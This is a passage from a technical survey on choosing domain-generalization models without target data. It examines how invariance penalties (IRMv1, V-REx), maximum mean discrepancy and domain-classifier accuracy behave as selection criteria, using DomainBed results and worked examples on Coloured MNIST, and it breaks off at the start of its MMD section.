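# Invariance penalties, maximum mean discrepancy and domain-classifier accuracy as criteria for choosing models that generalize to new domains

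## Choosing a model without data from the domain where it will be used

Domain generalization is the task of training a model on data from several sources, such as hospitals, camera locations or drawing styles, so that it predicts well on a new source. Each training source is called a *training environment* and provides a labelled dataset with its own distribution of inputs and labels. The new source is called an *unseen domain*, and its distribution differs from all of theirs. Terra Incognita, a common benchmark, consists of animal photographs from four camera locations. Researchers train on three of the locations and measure accuracy on the fourth. In domain generalization, the developer has no data from the unseen domain, whereas in the related problem of *domain adaptation*, the developer has at least unlabelled inputs from it during training.

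The default training method is *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), which pools the data from all environments and adjusts the model to minimise its average loss (a score for how wrong its predictions are). The model is usually a neural network made up of a *representation*, the set of features it computes from an input, and a *head*, the final layer that turns those features into a prediction. Many specialised methods keep this arrangement and add a term to the loss that penalises features or predictions whose statistical properties differ between environments.

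Developers usually try several algorithms, learning rates and random seeds, and save copies of the network (checkpoints) during training. This produces a *candidate pool*, often dozens of trained models, of which they will deploy one. They choose it using a *selection criterion*, a number they can compute for every candidate. In ordinary machine learning that number is accuracy on held-out data, because held-out data and future data come from the same distribution. When the distributions differ, accuracy on held-out data is not guaranteed to match accuracy on future data, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. Three other criteria might work better, and developers can compute all of them from the training environments: the penalty of invariant risk minimization, the maximum mean discrepancy between environments, and the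 accuracy of a classifier that separates one environment from another.

### Three selection methods and their assumptions

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) standardized the usual selection methods in a software testbed called DomainBed. Published results had been hard to compare because some papers chose their hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, which training does not adjust) by little-studied heuristics. Others did not describe how they chose them, so they may have used the test data. The first release of DomainBed covered nine algorithms and seven image datasets, and the experiments involved training 45,900 networks.

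*Source validation* sets aside part of the data from each training environment (20% in DomainBed), pools these parts, and picks the candidate model with the highest accuracy on the pooled data. This assumes that the unseen domain resembles the training environments.

In *leave-one-domain-out validation*, the developer takes each hyperparameter setting and trains one model per training environment, leaving that environment out and then measuring the model's accuracy on it. The developer picks the setting with the best average accuracy and uses it to train a final model on all the environments. This method assumes that the training environments and the unseen domain are drawn from the same distribution over domains. Because it scores a hyperparameter setting by averaging over several models, it cannot rank networks that are already trained.

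*Oracle selection* uses labelled data from the unseen domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider it valid for benchmarking, but include it as a reference point. They restrict it to 20 queries per algorithm, one for each hyperparameter setting, at the last training step only. Yu and colleagues describe a subtler way to leak the same information, in which researchers use test results to narrow the range of hyperparameters and then search within that range without appearing to use test data.

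Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, at least as hard as fitting the model, so it requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. Different algorithms rest on different assumptions, and it is unclear in advance which is correct. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore call an algorithm without a selection method incomplete. For example, a method may add a penalty with weight λ to the ERM loss. At λ = 0 it is plain ERM, and at a large λ it may produce a very different model, so choosing the method does not determine which model to deploy.

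Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two candidates disagree on some input x. One possible unseen domain consists only of x with the first candidate's label, and another consists only of x with the second candidate's label. A rule that uses only the training environments makes the same choice (or the same random draw) in both cases, so it cannot be certain to pick a best model in both. Such extreme domains are not the main concern in practice, and the proof does not rule out useful selection when shifts have some structure. It applies to source validation as much as to the alternatives.

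In DomainBed, ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains with source validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.9% with the oracle. Most of the leave-one-domain-out deficit comes from a single artificial dataset, Coloured MNIST. The gap between source validation and the oracle is a rough estimate of how much accuracy a better criterion could gain from the same pool, because the oracle had to ignore intermediate checkpoints. Without Coloured MNIST, this gap is about 1.2 points for ERM, and most of it comes from Terra Incognita, where the oracle gained 5.5 points. Yu and colleagues found gaps between 0.07 and 1.26 points in four groups of test domains from two larger image collections. So on most of these benchmarks, even a perfect criterion would have improved accuracy little, at least with candidate pools like these.

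In a recent test, using leave-one-domain-out scores to choose a model did not clearly improve accuracy on new domains. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (Zaveri, 2026) kept the 16 best of 64 hyperparameter settings by source validation, then chose the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out score (the mean over environments minus the standard deviation). On 14 unseen domains from two datasets, this rule gained 0.097 percentage points over source validation, with a 95% interval from -0.685 to +0.960, which is consistent with a modest gain or a modest loss. Accuracy rose on five domains and fell on nine, with changes on single domains as large as +2.7 and -4.3 points. By construction, the chosen setting's leave-one-domain-out score was never worse than that of the setting picked by source validation, so a better score did not reliably lead to better accuracy on unseen domains.

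Zaveri also finalized the rule before starting any work on those two datasets, a precaution that many comparisons lack. Someone who tries ten selection rules on a benchmark and reports the best one has used the unseen domains to choose the rule, even if the rule itself needs no data from them.

### Coloured MNIST

Source validation can also fail completely. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) introduced the standard demonstration, Coloured MNIST. The paper divides the handwritten digits of MNIST into two classes of roughly equal size, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, then flips a quarter of the labels at random, so the shape of the digit agrees with the label 75% of the time in every environment. It also colours each image red or green. Colour agrees with the label 90% of the time in one training environment, 80% in the other, and 10% in the unseen domain. Colour is therefore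 a *shortcut feature*, one that predicts the label in the training environments but usually disagrees with it in the unseen domain.

A model that uses only one of the two cues has the following expected accuracy:

| Model | Training environment, colour agrees 90% | Training environment, colour agrees 80% | Training average | Unseen domain, colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
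| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Source validation favours the colour model by ten points, but that model scores 65 points lower than the shape model on the unseen domain. Giving a model both cues does not help. When colour and shape point to different classes, colour is right about 65% of the time in the pooled training data, so the most accurate rule on that data is to follow colour always. Leave-one-domain-out validation also favours the colour model, because a colour rule learned in either training environment scores 80% or 90% in the other. The networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained with ERM reached 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the unseen domain, where random guessing would score 50%.

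Coloured MNIST is extreme by design. The correlation between colour and label reverses in the test domain, and label noise makes digit shape less predictive than colour in the training domains. In the other six DomainBed datasets, as Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note, the domain changes what the images look like but probably not which label an image should have. This plausibly explains why source validation works tolerably on those datasets but fails on Coloured MNIST. A developer with a new problem usually does not know whether it resembles Coloured MNIST or the other six.

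### Where the three values come from

In the training data, colour's agreement with the label changes from 90% to 80%. The *invariance penalty* is an attempt to measure such changes. Its practical form, IRMv1, is the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to a multiplier on the model's output. It is zero when no small rescaling of the output would lower the loss in any environment. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed the penalty for training and did not use it to select models. In their experiments on synthetic data, they set its weight by cross-validation on one of the training environments. On Coloured MNIST, they used the test environment for selection, which *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) criticises as unrealistic. The idea of using a penalty for selection came from others. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention a 2019 proposal by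 Isabela Albuquerque and colleagues to select models by the training loss, which often includes a method's own penalty.

*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) is a distance between two samples, computed from average similarities within and between them. Here the samples are the features of examples from two environments. In an early use of MMD as a selection criterion in deep learning, Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Domain Confusion*, used it to decide where in a network to insert an extra layer and how wide to make it. They were working on domain adaptation, so they minimized the MMD between the source data and the target data on which they meant to use the model. *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization* (2023) extended MMD to selection without target data by adding it to the validation loss.

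*Domain-classifier accuracy* is the share of examples that a separate classifier assigns to the correct environment when its only input is the model's representation. Using it to choose hyperparameters without target labels goes back at least to Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. They recommend observing both the test error on the source domain and the error of the domain classifier, and they report that adaptation generally went better when the source error was low and the domain classifier's error was high. This was again domain adaptation, so their classifier separated source data from unlabelled target data, and a high error meant that it could not reliably tell the two apart from the representation. When only training environments are available, a high error means that the classifier cannot reliably tell those environments apart, and the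 unseen domain is not measured.

*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluation methods by the test data they require. With labelled data, one can test performance, and with unlabelled data, one can try to predict it. With neither, one can only examine properties of the model or its training data, such as invariance, and hope that they underpin generalization. The early successes of MMD and domain classifiers relied on unlabelled target data, so they are only indirect evidence that these criteria work for choosing models from training environments alone.

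### A training penalty is not yet a selection criterion

All three values began as, or soon became, quantities to minimize during training. A *training penalty* is part of the loss, so training changes the model's parameters to reduce it. A *selection criterion* is used to compare finished models without changing them. These models may come from different algorithms and may never have had the value in their loss. A penalty needs a usable gradient, but an evaluation metric need not be optimizable at all, according to the 2024 survey.

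DomainBed shows how far the two roles can come apart. On Coloured MNIST, IRM trains with the invariance penalty, the MMD algorithm trains with maximum mean discrepancy, and DANN (domain-adversarial neural networks) trains the representation to defeat a domain classifier. These are the accuracies of the selected models in the unseen domain, from the experiments of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz:

| Training algorithm | Source validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
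|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 10.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| IRM | 10.1% | 10.0% | 65.2% |
| MMD | 10.5% | 22.8% | 50.2% |
| DANN | 10.0% | 10.2% | 29.3% |

For each algorithm, source validation and the oracle selected models from the same random search over 20 hyperparameter settings. Training with the invariance penalty did produce good models, but source validation passed them over for models that scored 55 points lower. The table doesn't show whether the penalty would have identified the good models, because nobody used it as a selection criterion. DANN's poor results also don't settle whether domain-classifier accuracy is a bad criterion, because they show only what happens when training pushes that accuracy down.

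### What it would mean for a value to work

Evidence about these values comes in several forms that are easy to run together. One form concerns ranking: do candidates with lower values tend to have higher accuracy on the unseen domain? The usual statistic is *Spearman's rho*, the correlation between two rankings of the same candidates. For n candidates without ties it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

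where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of candidate i. It runs from -1 (exactly opposite orders) through 0 (no monotone relation) to 1 (identical orders). For all three values low is supposed to be good, so a useful value should have a rho with accuracy close to -1.

A developer deploys only one model, though, and a criterion that ranks models well overall can still pick a bad one. Suppose lower values should indicate higher accuracy, and a criterion orders 49 of 50 candidates perfectly but gives the lowest value to the least accurate one. Rho is still -0.88, a strong correlation, but selecting the lowest value picks the worst model. A criterion can also pick a good model while ranking the rest in random order.

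Liu and colleagues tried selecting checkpoints by calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On OfficeHome, a dataset with 65 classes, the untrained network at step 0 had the lowest error in about 95% of runs, and the selected models averaged roughly 2% accuracy on the unseen domain. A network that has learned nothing can spread its confidence almost evenly over the classes, so that its low confidence matches its low accuracy. Invariance penalties, maximum mean discrepancy and domain-classifier accuracy measure different things from calibration error, but any criterion that an uninformative model can satisfy can fail in the same way.

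In experiments by Tzeng and colleagues, MMD ranked the network's three fully connected layers in the correct order of accuracy, but a random ranking would be correct one time in six. They also tried widths for the new layer in powers of two from 64 to 4,096. The width with the lowest MMD, 256, was not the most accurate, but it avoided the poor results near both extremes. Studies should therefore report separately whether a criterion picks the best model and whether it picks one close to the best.

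It also matters whether a criterion adds information beyond source validation accuracy, which the developer already has. If a pool mixes barely trained and well-trained networks, a criterion that merely tracks training progress would correlate with accuracy on the unseen domain, but source validation accuracy would already separate the same candidates. The fairer test compares candidates with nearly equal source accuracy, and there are often enough of them to do so. In 391 of the 540 training runs that Liu and colleagues examined, more than one checkpoint was within half a percentage point of the best source accuracy. On Coloured MNIST, however, using the criterion only to break near-ties would not be enough, because the shape model is ten points less accurate than the colour model in the training environments. The shape model would be chosen only if the selection rule gave the criterion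 enough weight to offset that gap.

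## What a low invariance penalty says about a model

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is meant to make a model rely on features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. On Coloured MNIST, shape is such a feature because it agrees with the label 75% of the time in both training environments, whereas colour agrees 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. The IRMv1 penalty is a heavily simplified test of this property. It takes little compute to calculate for any trained network, but it is zero, or nearly zero, for several kinds of model that have learned nothing invariant.

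### From one head for every environment to one derivative

Arjovsky and colleagues define invariance through the head. Take a representation Φ and find, for each environment e separately, the head w that gives the lowest average loss there. This average loss is the *risk*, written $R_e(w \circ \Phi)$. If one and the same head is optimal in every environment, that head together with Φ is an *invariant predictor*. For squared loss and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classification), the best head depends only on the expected label given the features, so the definition comes down to a condition on the data:

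$$\mathbb{E}_e[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h] = \mathbb{E}_{e'}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h]$$

for every pair of training environments and every feature value h that occurs in both. A representation that contains only shape satisfies this on Coloured MNIST, and one that contains only colour does not.

IRM then looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total risk:

$$\min_{\Phi, w} \sum_e R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \text{ for every } e.$$

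Each constraint contains its own minimization, which makes the problem very hard to solve for a neural network. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky's (2019) doctoral thesis, explains that he and his co-authors made training feasible by replacing the constraints with a penalty that measures how far the head is from optimal in each environment.

The obvious choice is the squared distance between the head in use and the best head for environment e, which for a linear head and squared loss comes from ordinary linear regression. Arjovsky rejects it using a small example. A feature $X_1$ has variance σ², the label is $X_1$ plus noise of variance σ², and a second feature $X_2$ is the label plus noise of variance 1. The environments differ in σ², say 10 in one and 20 in the other. The coefficient linking $X_1$ to the label is always 1, but the best use of $X_2$ changes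 with σ², so $X_2$ is the shortcut. Let the representation be $(X_1, cX_2)$, where c sets how much of the shortcut gets through, and let the head be (1, 0), which ignores the second entry. At c = 0 this head is optimal and the distance is zero. At any other c, the squared distance works out as

$$\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+1}\right)^2\left(1+\frac{1}{c^2}\right).$$

For σ² = 10, the distance is about 83 at c = 0.1, 1.7 at c = 1 and 0.83 at c = 10. It is discontinuous at c = 0, the solution one wants, because the regression compensates for a tiny c with an enormous coefficient. It also falls as the shortcut grows, when it should rise. Arjovsky describes it as approaching zero for large c, but in this example it levels off just below 0.83. Heavy regularization of the regression did not fix the problem.

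The trouble comes from a matrix inversion. The best linear head solves the equations $\mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]w = \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y]$, and solving for w means inverting the matrix on the left. Arjovsky leaves the equations unsolved and measures how badly the current head violates them:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi\Phi^\top]w - \mathbb{E}_e[\Phi Y] \right\|^2.$$

In the example this equals $c^2\sigma^4$, or 100c² for σ² = 10, which is smooth and zero only at c = 0.

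One loophole remains. Multiplying the features by a small number and dividing the head by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged but drives this penalty towards zero. Arjovsky closes it by fixing the head. For linear predictors, he and his co-authors proved that a fixed head consisting of the single number 1 is enough: any linear predictor that some representation and shared optimal head can produce is also a one-dimensional representation multiplied by 1. The whole network f now plays the part of the representation, and the penalty becomes the squared derivative of the risk with respect to a multiplier on the output:

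$$P_e(f) = \left( \frac{d}{dw} R_e(w \cdot f)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^2.$$

This is the IRMv1 penalty. The training method of the same name sums it over environments, multiplies the sum by a weight λ, and adds the result to the ERM loss. If a network has several outputs, w multiplies all of them.

### What the derivative measures

Squared loss and cross-entropy are convex in w, so the derivative at w = 1 is zero exactly when no other multiplier would give a lower risk, as Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, spell out. For squared loss, $R_e(w \cdot f) = \mathbb{E}_e[(wf-Y)^2]$, and differentiating gives

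$$P_e(f) = 4\left(\mathbb{E}_e[f(f-Y)]\right)^2.$$

Invariance requires a condition to hold at every feature value, whereas a zero penalty requires only one equation to hold per environment, no matter how many features the network computes. That equation averages over inputs, so outputs that are too strong on some inputs can cancel outputs that are too weak on others. An invariant predictor with its optimal head always has zero penalty, but a model with zero penalty need not be invariant.

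On Coloured MNIST the calculation is short. Suppose a model uses one feature x, equal to +1 or -1, and outputs the logit ax. If the feature agrees with the label in a fraction p of an environment's examples, the derivative of the cross-entropy there is

$$a\,(\text{sigmoid}(a) - p), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

Sigmoid(a) is the model's stated confidence, so the penalty compares confidence with the actual agreement rate. For a shape-only model with a = ln 3 ≈ 1.10, confidence is 75% and the penalty is zero in both environments. A colour-only model does best on the pooled data with a = 1.73, which gives a confidence of 85%. That is five points too low in one environment and five points too high in the other, so the penalty is (1.73 × 0.05)² ≈ 0.0075 in each. The best predictor on the pooled data adds the two logits together, and is the ideal result of ERM:

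| Model | Logit | Penalty in each training environment | Mean cross-entropy in training | Accuracy in unseen domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Shape only | ±1.10 | 0 | 0.56 | 75% |
| Colour only | ±1.73 | 0.0075 | 0.42 | 10% |
| Shape and colour | ±1.10 ± 1.73 | 0.0033 | 0.35 | 10% |

So the penalty separates shape from colour, as intended, but the gap is small because it depends on how much the training environments differ. With agreement rates of 86% and 84%, the colour model's penalty would be 0.0003. The colour model's penalty in the unseen domain would be about 1.7, but the developer cannot measure it. The gap is also small compared with the differences in loss. If models are ranked by average loss plus λ times the average penalty, the shape model ranks above the model with both cues only if λ is above about 62. The penalty also depends on a model's confidence,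 so a shape-only model with a = 1.45, which is 81% confident, has the same penalty as the colour model.

### Constant outputs and memorized labels

The constant model in the table has a zero penalty because multiplying its zero output by anything still gives zero. If the class frequencies are unbalanced but the same in every environment, a constant logit that matches them also has a zero penalty. Arjovsky acknowledges the zero-output case and points out that the ERM term in the training objective would discard such a predictor. Ranking finished models by the penalty alone leaves out the ERM term, so it doesn't rule out such a predictor.

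Training can reach this solution in practice. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports results for IRMv1 on a synthetic classification task and two variants of Coloured MNIST. With the ordinary penalty method, the average loss was 0.69 on training and test data in all three, which is what a constant zero logit gives (ln 2 ≈ 0.693). On one of the Coloured MNIST variants, ERM had a loss of 0.36 in training and 1.44 in the test domain. The IRMv1 model probably ignored its input, but its test loss was less than half of ERM's because its predictions were never confident. On the other variant, a different optimization method brought IRMv1's loss to 0.17 in training and 0.47 in test, so the penalty does not always lead to a constant output.

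A model that is uninformative on some inputs can also have a penalty of zero. For example, a model could use shape on red digits, with logit ±1.10, and output a logit of zero on green ones. Shape predicts the label correctly for 75% of the red digits in both environments, and the green digits contribute nothing to the derivative, so the penalty is exactly zero. The model is right 62.5% of the time if it guesses on the green digits.

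Memorization produces low penalties in a very different way. Suppose a network fits every training example, flipped labels included, with a logit of size c on the correct side. The derivative then has size c × sigmoid(-c):

| Logit size c | Confidence | Penalty on training data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.072 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.0052 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0000002 |

By c = 4 the penalty is already below that of the colour-only model. This holds whichever features the network uses to fit the labels. It could, for example, rely on colour for most digits and memorize the exceptions. Further training tends to increase the margins of a network that already fits its data, so the penalty on training data can fall steadily over the last checkpoints of a run for this reason alone.

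### Predictors that use the shortcut and have zero penalty

Constant predictors are easy to exclude by their accuracy, and memorization is a problem only when the model is evaluated on the data it fitted. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) identifies a problem that remains even with unlimited data. The paper reduces Coloured MNIST to two bits, one for shape and one for colour, and a label Y that is +1 or -1. The shape bit $X_1$ disagrees with Y with probability α in every environment, while the colour bit $X_2$ disagrees with Y with probability $\beta_e$, which varies between environments. The two kinds of disagreement are independent.

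Consider predictors of the form $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ under squared loss. Let $r = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$ be the correlations of shape and colour with the label. The zero-penalty condition $\mathbb{E}_e[f(f-Y)] = 0$ becomes

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2rb_e w_1w_2 = rw_1 + b_ew_2.$$

It has to hold for two environments with different values of $b_e$. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves $2rw_1w_2 = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the constant zero ($w_1 = 0$) and the correct shape-only predictor ($w_1 = r$). The other way is

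$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2r}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4r^2}}.$$

These predictors use colour, but their formula does not contain $b_e$, so they have zero penalty in every environment of this type. Collecting more such environments would not rule them out. They exist when $r^2 > 1/2$, that is, when α is below 0.1464 or above 0.8536. The original Coloured MNIST has α = 0.25, so these two solutions do not arise there. Kamath and colleagues credit the closed form to Léon Bottou, a co-inventor of IRM, and report the same phenomenon with logistic loss for α below 0.077.

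For α = 0.1, and training environments in which colour disagrees with the label 20% and 25% of the time, the weights are 0.625 on shape and 0.331 on colour. Kamath and colleagues give these losses (half the squared error):

| Predictor | Training, colour disagrees 20% | Training, colour disagrees 25% | Unseen, colour disagrees 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape only, zero penalty | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
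| Shape and colour, zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Constant zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Minimizing the loss among zero-penalty predictors selects the one in the third row, which relies on colour more than ERM does and has a higher loss in the unseen domain. ERM's penalty is only about 0.000007 in each environment, so the penalty would hardly distinguish the four predictors on a realistic sample.

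However, the first three predictors all classify every input by its shape and have 90% accuracy in all three environments, so they differ only in confidence. Colour never outweighs shape at other values of α below 0.1464 either, because the formulas imply $w_1^2 + w_2^2 = 1/2$ with $w_1$ at least 1/2. For someone who cares about accuracy, this counterexample is therefore milder than the losses suggest, but it shows that a model with zero penalty can still use the shortcut. It also relies on strong assumptions, namely exact knowledge of each distribution, two binary features with independent errors, and a shape error rate that never changes.

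Kamath and colleagues also trained networks on Coloured MNIST with squared loss, repeating each method 100 times with random hyperparameters. On the original version, IRMv1 networks generally had a lower test loss than ERM networks. But the network with the lowest IRMv1 objective in the training environments, with λ set to a million, had a notably higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero. At that weight, the objective consists almost entirely of the penalty. Selecting almost entirely on the penalty therefore picked a poor network on the problem that motivated the penalty, even though IRMv1 should find the shape predictor there according to the two-bit analysis.

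The same paper gives another example, using full invariance rather than the IRMv1 simplification. Two features each have a stable relation to the label, and a predictor built on either one is invariant across all possible environments. The first predictor's loss is always 0.47, while the second's is below 0.47 in the training environments but rises to 0.50 in the worst new environment, no better than always predicting zero. Both have zero penalty, and training loss favours the second predictor despite its higher worst-case loss. The second predictor's loss varies because its feature is informative less often in some environments, even though what the feature indicates about the label never changes.

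### Invariance that ends with the training environments

A relation may also be truly invariant across the training environments but change in a new one. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, work out how many training environments it takes to prevent this. They assume that each example has invariant features, whose distribution given the label never changes, and $d_e$ environmental features, whose mean and variance given the label depend on the environment. Both kinds are Gaussian within each class. They also assume that the class frequencies are fixed, the input is a function of the features that loses no information, and the learner has infinite data from each training environment.

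If the representation is linear and there are more than $d_e$ training environments, then, except in degenerate cases, any representation with a shared, non-zero optimal head uses only the invariant features. If there are $d_e$ environments or fewer and their environmental means are linearly independent, there is always a predictor that looks invariant but uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the correct one.

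A model can have a low invariance penalty and still rely on unstable features, because a learner can combine them into one that is stable across the training environments. Take two background features, each with variance 1, in two environments. For the positive class, their means are 2 and 1 in the first environment and 1 and 2 in the second, with the signs reversed for the negative class. Each feature's relation to the label changes between environments, but their sum has a mean of 3 for the positive class in both. A classifier based on the sum is right about 98% of the time in both environments, and its penalty is zero because the same head is optimal in both. In an unseen domain where both means are -1 for the positive class, its accuracy is about 8%. Each additional environment adds one equation that the combination has to satisfy, so the number of environments needed to rule out such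 combinations grows with the number of environmental features. Benchmarks such as Terra Incognita have three training environments, and photographs plausibly have more than three features that depend on the place.

For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that would go undetected with any reasonable number of environments. They draw a ball around the centre of each cluster of environmental features seen in training, with the balls large enough to hold nearly all of the training data. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside the balls and behaves exactly like ERM outside them. The penalty comes only from training data outside the balls, and with high-dimensional features there is almost none. For 100 environmental features and balls whose squared radius is twice the expected squared distance from the centre, the bound on that fraction is $e^{-12.5}$,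 or about four examples in a million, and the penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction. A new domain whose centre is far enough from all of the training clusters falls almost entirely outside the balls, so the predictor matches ERM on nearly every input there. If the environmental features are also reversed strongly enough, the predictor's error rate in that domain is more than 97%, minus a small correction.

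This existence proof shows that a tiny penalty alone doesn't guarantee good predictions far from the training data. It doesn't show that gradient descent finds the predictor it constructs, which is rather contrived. That predictor would also pass source validation, because it is identical to the correct one on nearly all of the training distribution. Similarly, the two candidates in Liu and colleagues' proof differ only where the developer has no data.

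In an example from Kamath and colleagues that doesn't rely on an unusual predictor, the environments lie along a continuous path. In the first quarter of the path, shape agrees with the label 90% of the time and only colour varies. After that, colour stays fixed and the reliability of shape starts to change. A developer with infinitely many environments from the first quarter would correctly find that shape is invariant there, but this finding would not hold for the rest of the path.

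### Equal losses, and when the right model fails the test

So far the problem has been low penalties for bad models. A good model can also have a high penalty, which is clearest for the main alternative to IRMv1. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, proposed *V-REx*, whose penalty is the variance of the risks across training environments:

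$$\text{Var}(R_1(f), \ldots, R_m(f)).$$

The V-REx penalty, the variance of the loss across environments, behaves much like the IRMv1 penalty on Coloured MNIST. The shape model's loss is 0.56 in both environments, so its variance is zero. The colour model's losses are 0.34 and 0.51, with a variance of 0.0075, the same value as its IRMv1 penalty. Trained networks also had similar accuracy in the unseen domain, 68.7% for V-REx and 66.9% for IRM. Both used hyperparameters that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen partly using test data. A constant zero logit also has zero variance, as does a network that has memorized all of its training data.

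V-REx requires the loss to be equal across environments, while IRM only requires the best prediction to be the same. When some environments are noisier than others, a predictor can meet IRM's requirement but not V-REx's. In Arjovsky's regression example, the correct predictor is $X_1$. Its mean squared error is the noise variance, which is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, so the V-REx penalty is 25. The IRMv1 penalty is zero, because the noise is unrelated to $X_1$ and no rescaling of the output would reduce the error. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly on tasks of this kind and that IRM succeeds. Their proof that equal risks recover the causes of the label assumes, among other things, that the label is equally predictable for every input.

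Something similar happens in classification if some cases are harder than others. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals where smoking has the same relation to lung cancer but the share of smokers differs. Suppose that the correct model is right on 95% of easy cases and 65% of hard ones, with matching confidence, and that easy cases make up 80% of one hospital's patients and 20% of another's. Its cross-entropy is 0.29 at the first hospital and 0.56 at the second. The V-REx penalty is 0.018, more than twice that of the colour model on Coloured MNIST, while the IRMv1 penalty is zero. Wong and colleagues show that methods requiring equal risks can misidentify the invariant features in this situation even with infinite data. IRM identifies them in the limit but needs more data to do so. Their method reweights the examples to correct for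 the different mix of cases, then compares the losses.

IRMv1 has no such advantage in classification when label noise consists of flipped labels. Suppose the labels match shape 90% of the time in one environment, where annotators are careful, and 80% of the time in another, where they are careless. A shape-only model fitted to the pooled data then has an IRMv1 penalty of 0.0075 in each environment and a V-REx penalty of 0.0075, the same values as the colour model in the original problem. The penalties alone therefore don't show whether a shortcut is unstable or the labels are noisier in one environment.

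### What held-out data fixes

Developers who use the penalty to select models should compute it on held-out examples from each training environment, where memorizing the training data does not make it low. Suppose that a network gives every example a logit of size 10 and is right on 75% of the held-out data. The derivative is then about 10 × (1 - 0.75) = 2.5, and the penalty is 6.25, compared with 0.0000002 on the training data.

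The other failures remain. A predictor that always outputs zero has zero penalty on any data. The sum of two background features and the two-bit predictors that use colour have zero penalty on the true distributions, so a larger sample only tends to bring their estimated penalties closer to zero. Held-out examples also fall inside Rosenfeld and colleagues' balls nearly as often as training examples do. With 100 environmental features, a developer would need roughly 270,000 held-out examples to expect one outside the balls.

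Held-out estimates of the penalty are also noisy. For the correct shape model on Coloured MNIST, the true derivative is zero, but an estimate from n examples has a variance of about 0.23/n, which becomes the expected penalty when the estimate is squared. With 30 examples per environment, sampling error alone gives an expected penalty of 0.0075. Arjovsky suggests multiplying the derivatives from two separate samples, which removes the bias but not the noise. The constant zero predictor has no sampling error, so a rule that picks the lowest non-negative penalty will tend to pick it over the shape model. Kamath and colleagues found the same thing in training. After they changed the error rates of three environments by half a percentage point or less, only the constant still satisfied the IRMv1 condition exactly.

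A more sensible rule accepts any model whose penalty is below some tolerance ε and picks the one with the lowest loss. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, for certain linear and polynomial models in which shortcuts arise from confounders or effects of the label, the chosen model comes within a distance proportional to √ε of the ideal predictor. Halving the tolerance requires about four times as much data. The number of environments must also grow at least in proportion to the number of input dimensions, which would require far more environments than any image benchmark provides. On Coloured MNIST, a tolerance of 0.001 would select the shape model from the four in the earlier table, but a developer would have to know that 0.001 is small enough there and 0.01 is not.

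Ahuja and colleagues also identify a large class of problems where the penalty is of little use. If the probability of each label given the full input is the same in every environment, and only the mix of inputs changes, then ERM and IRM have the same ideal solution, with a penalty of zero. They suggest that many datasets of human-labelled images may have this property, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe the six DomainBed datasets other than Coloured MNIST in similar terms. On such datasets, well-fitted candidates would all have penalties near zero, and most of the remaining differences in penalty would come from overconfidence, underconfidence and sampling error. When Ahuja and colleagues built a version of Coloured MNIST with this property, neither ERM nor IRM was clearly better.

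## What maximum mean discrepancy and domain-classifier accuracy measure

When environments differ only in their mix of inputs, the invariance penalty detects almost nothing. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) and domain-classifier accuracy do respond to such differences, because they compare the features a model computes in different environments. In their basic form, both ignore the labels, so they can be at their minimum for a model that relies entirely on a shortcut and very high for one that generalizes well.

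### Average similarities within and between environments

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define MMD through functions whose average differs between two distributions. Let P and Q be the distributions of a model's features in two environments, and let F be a set of functions of those features. Then

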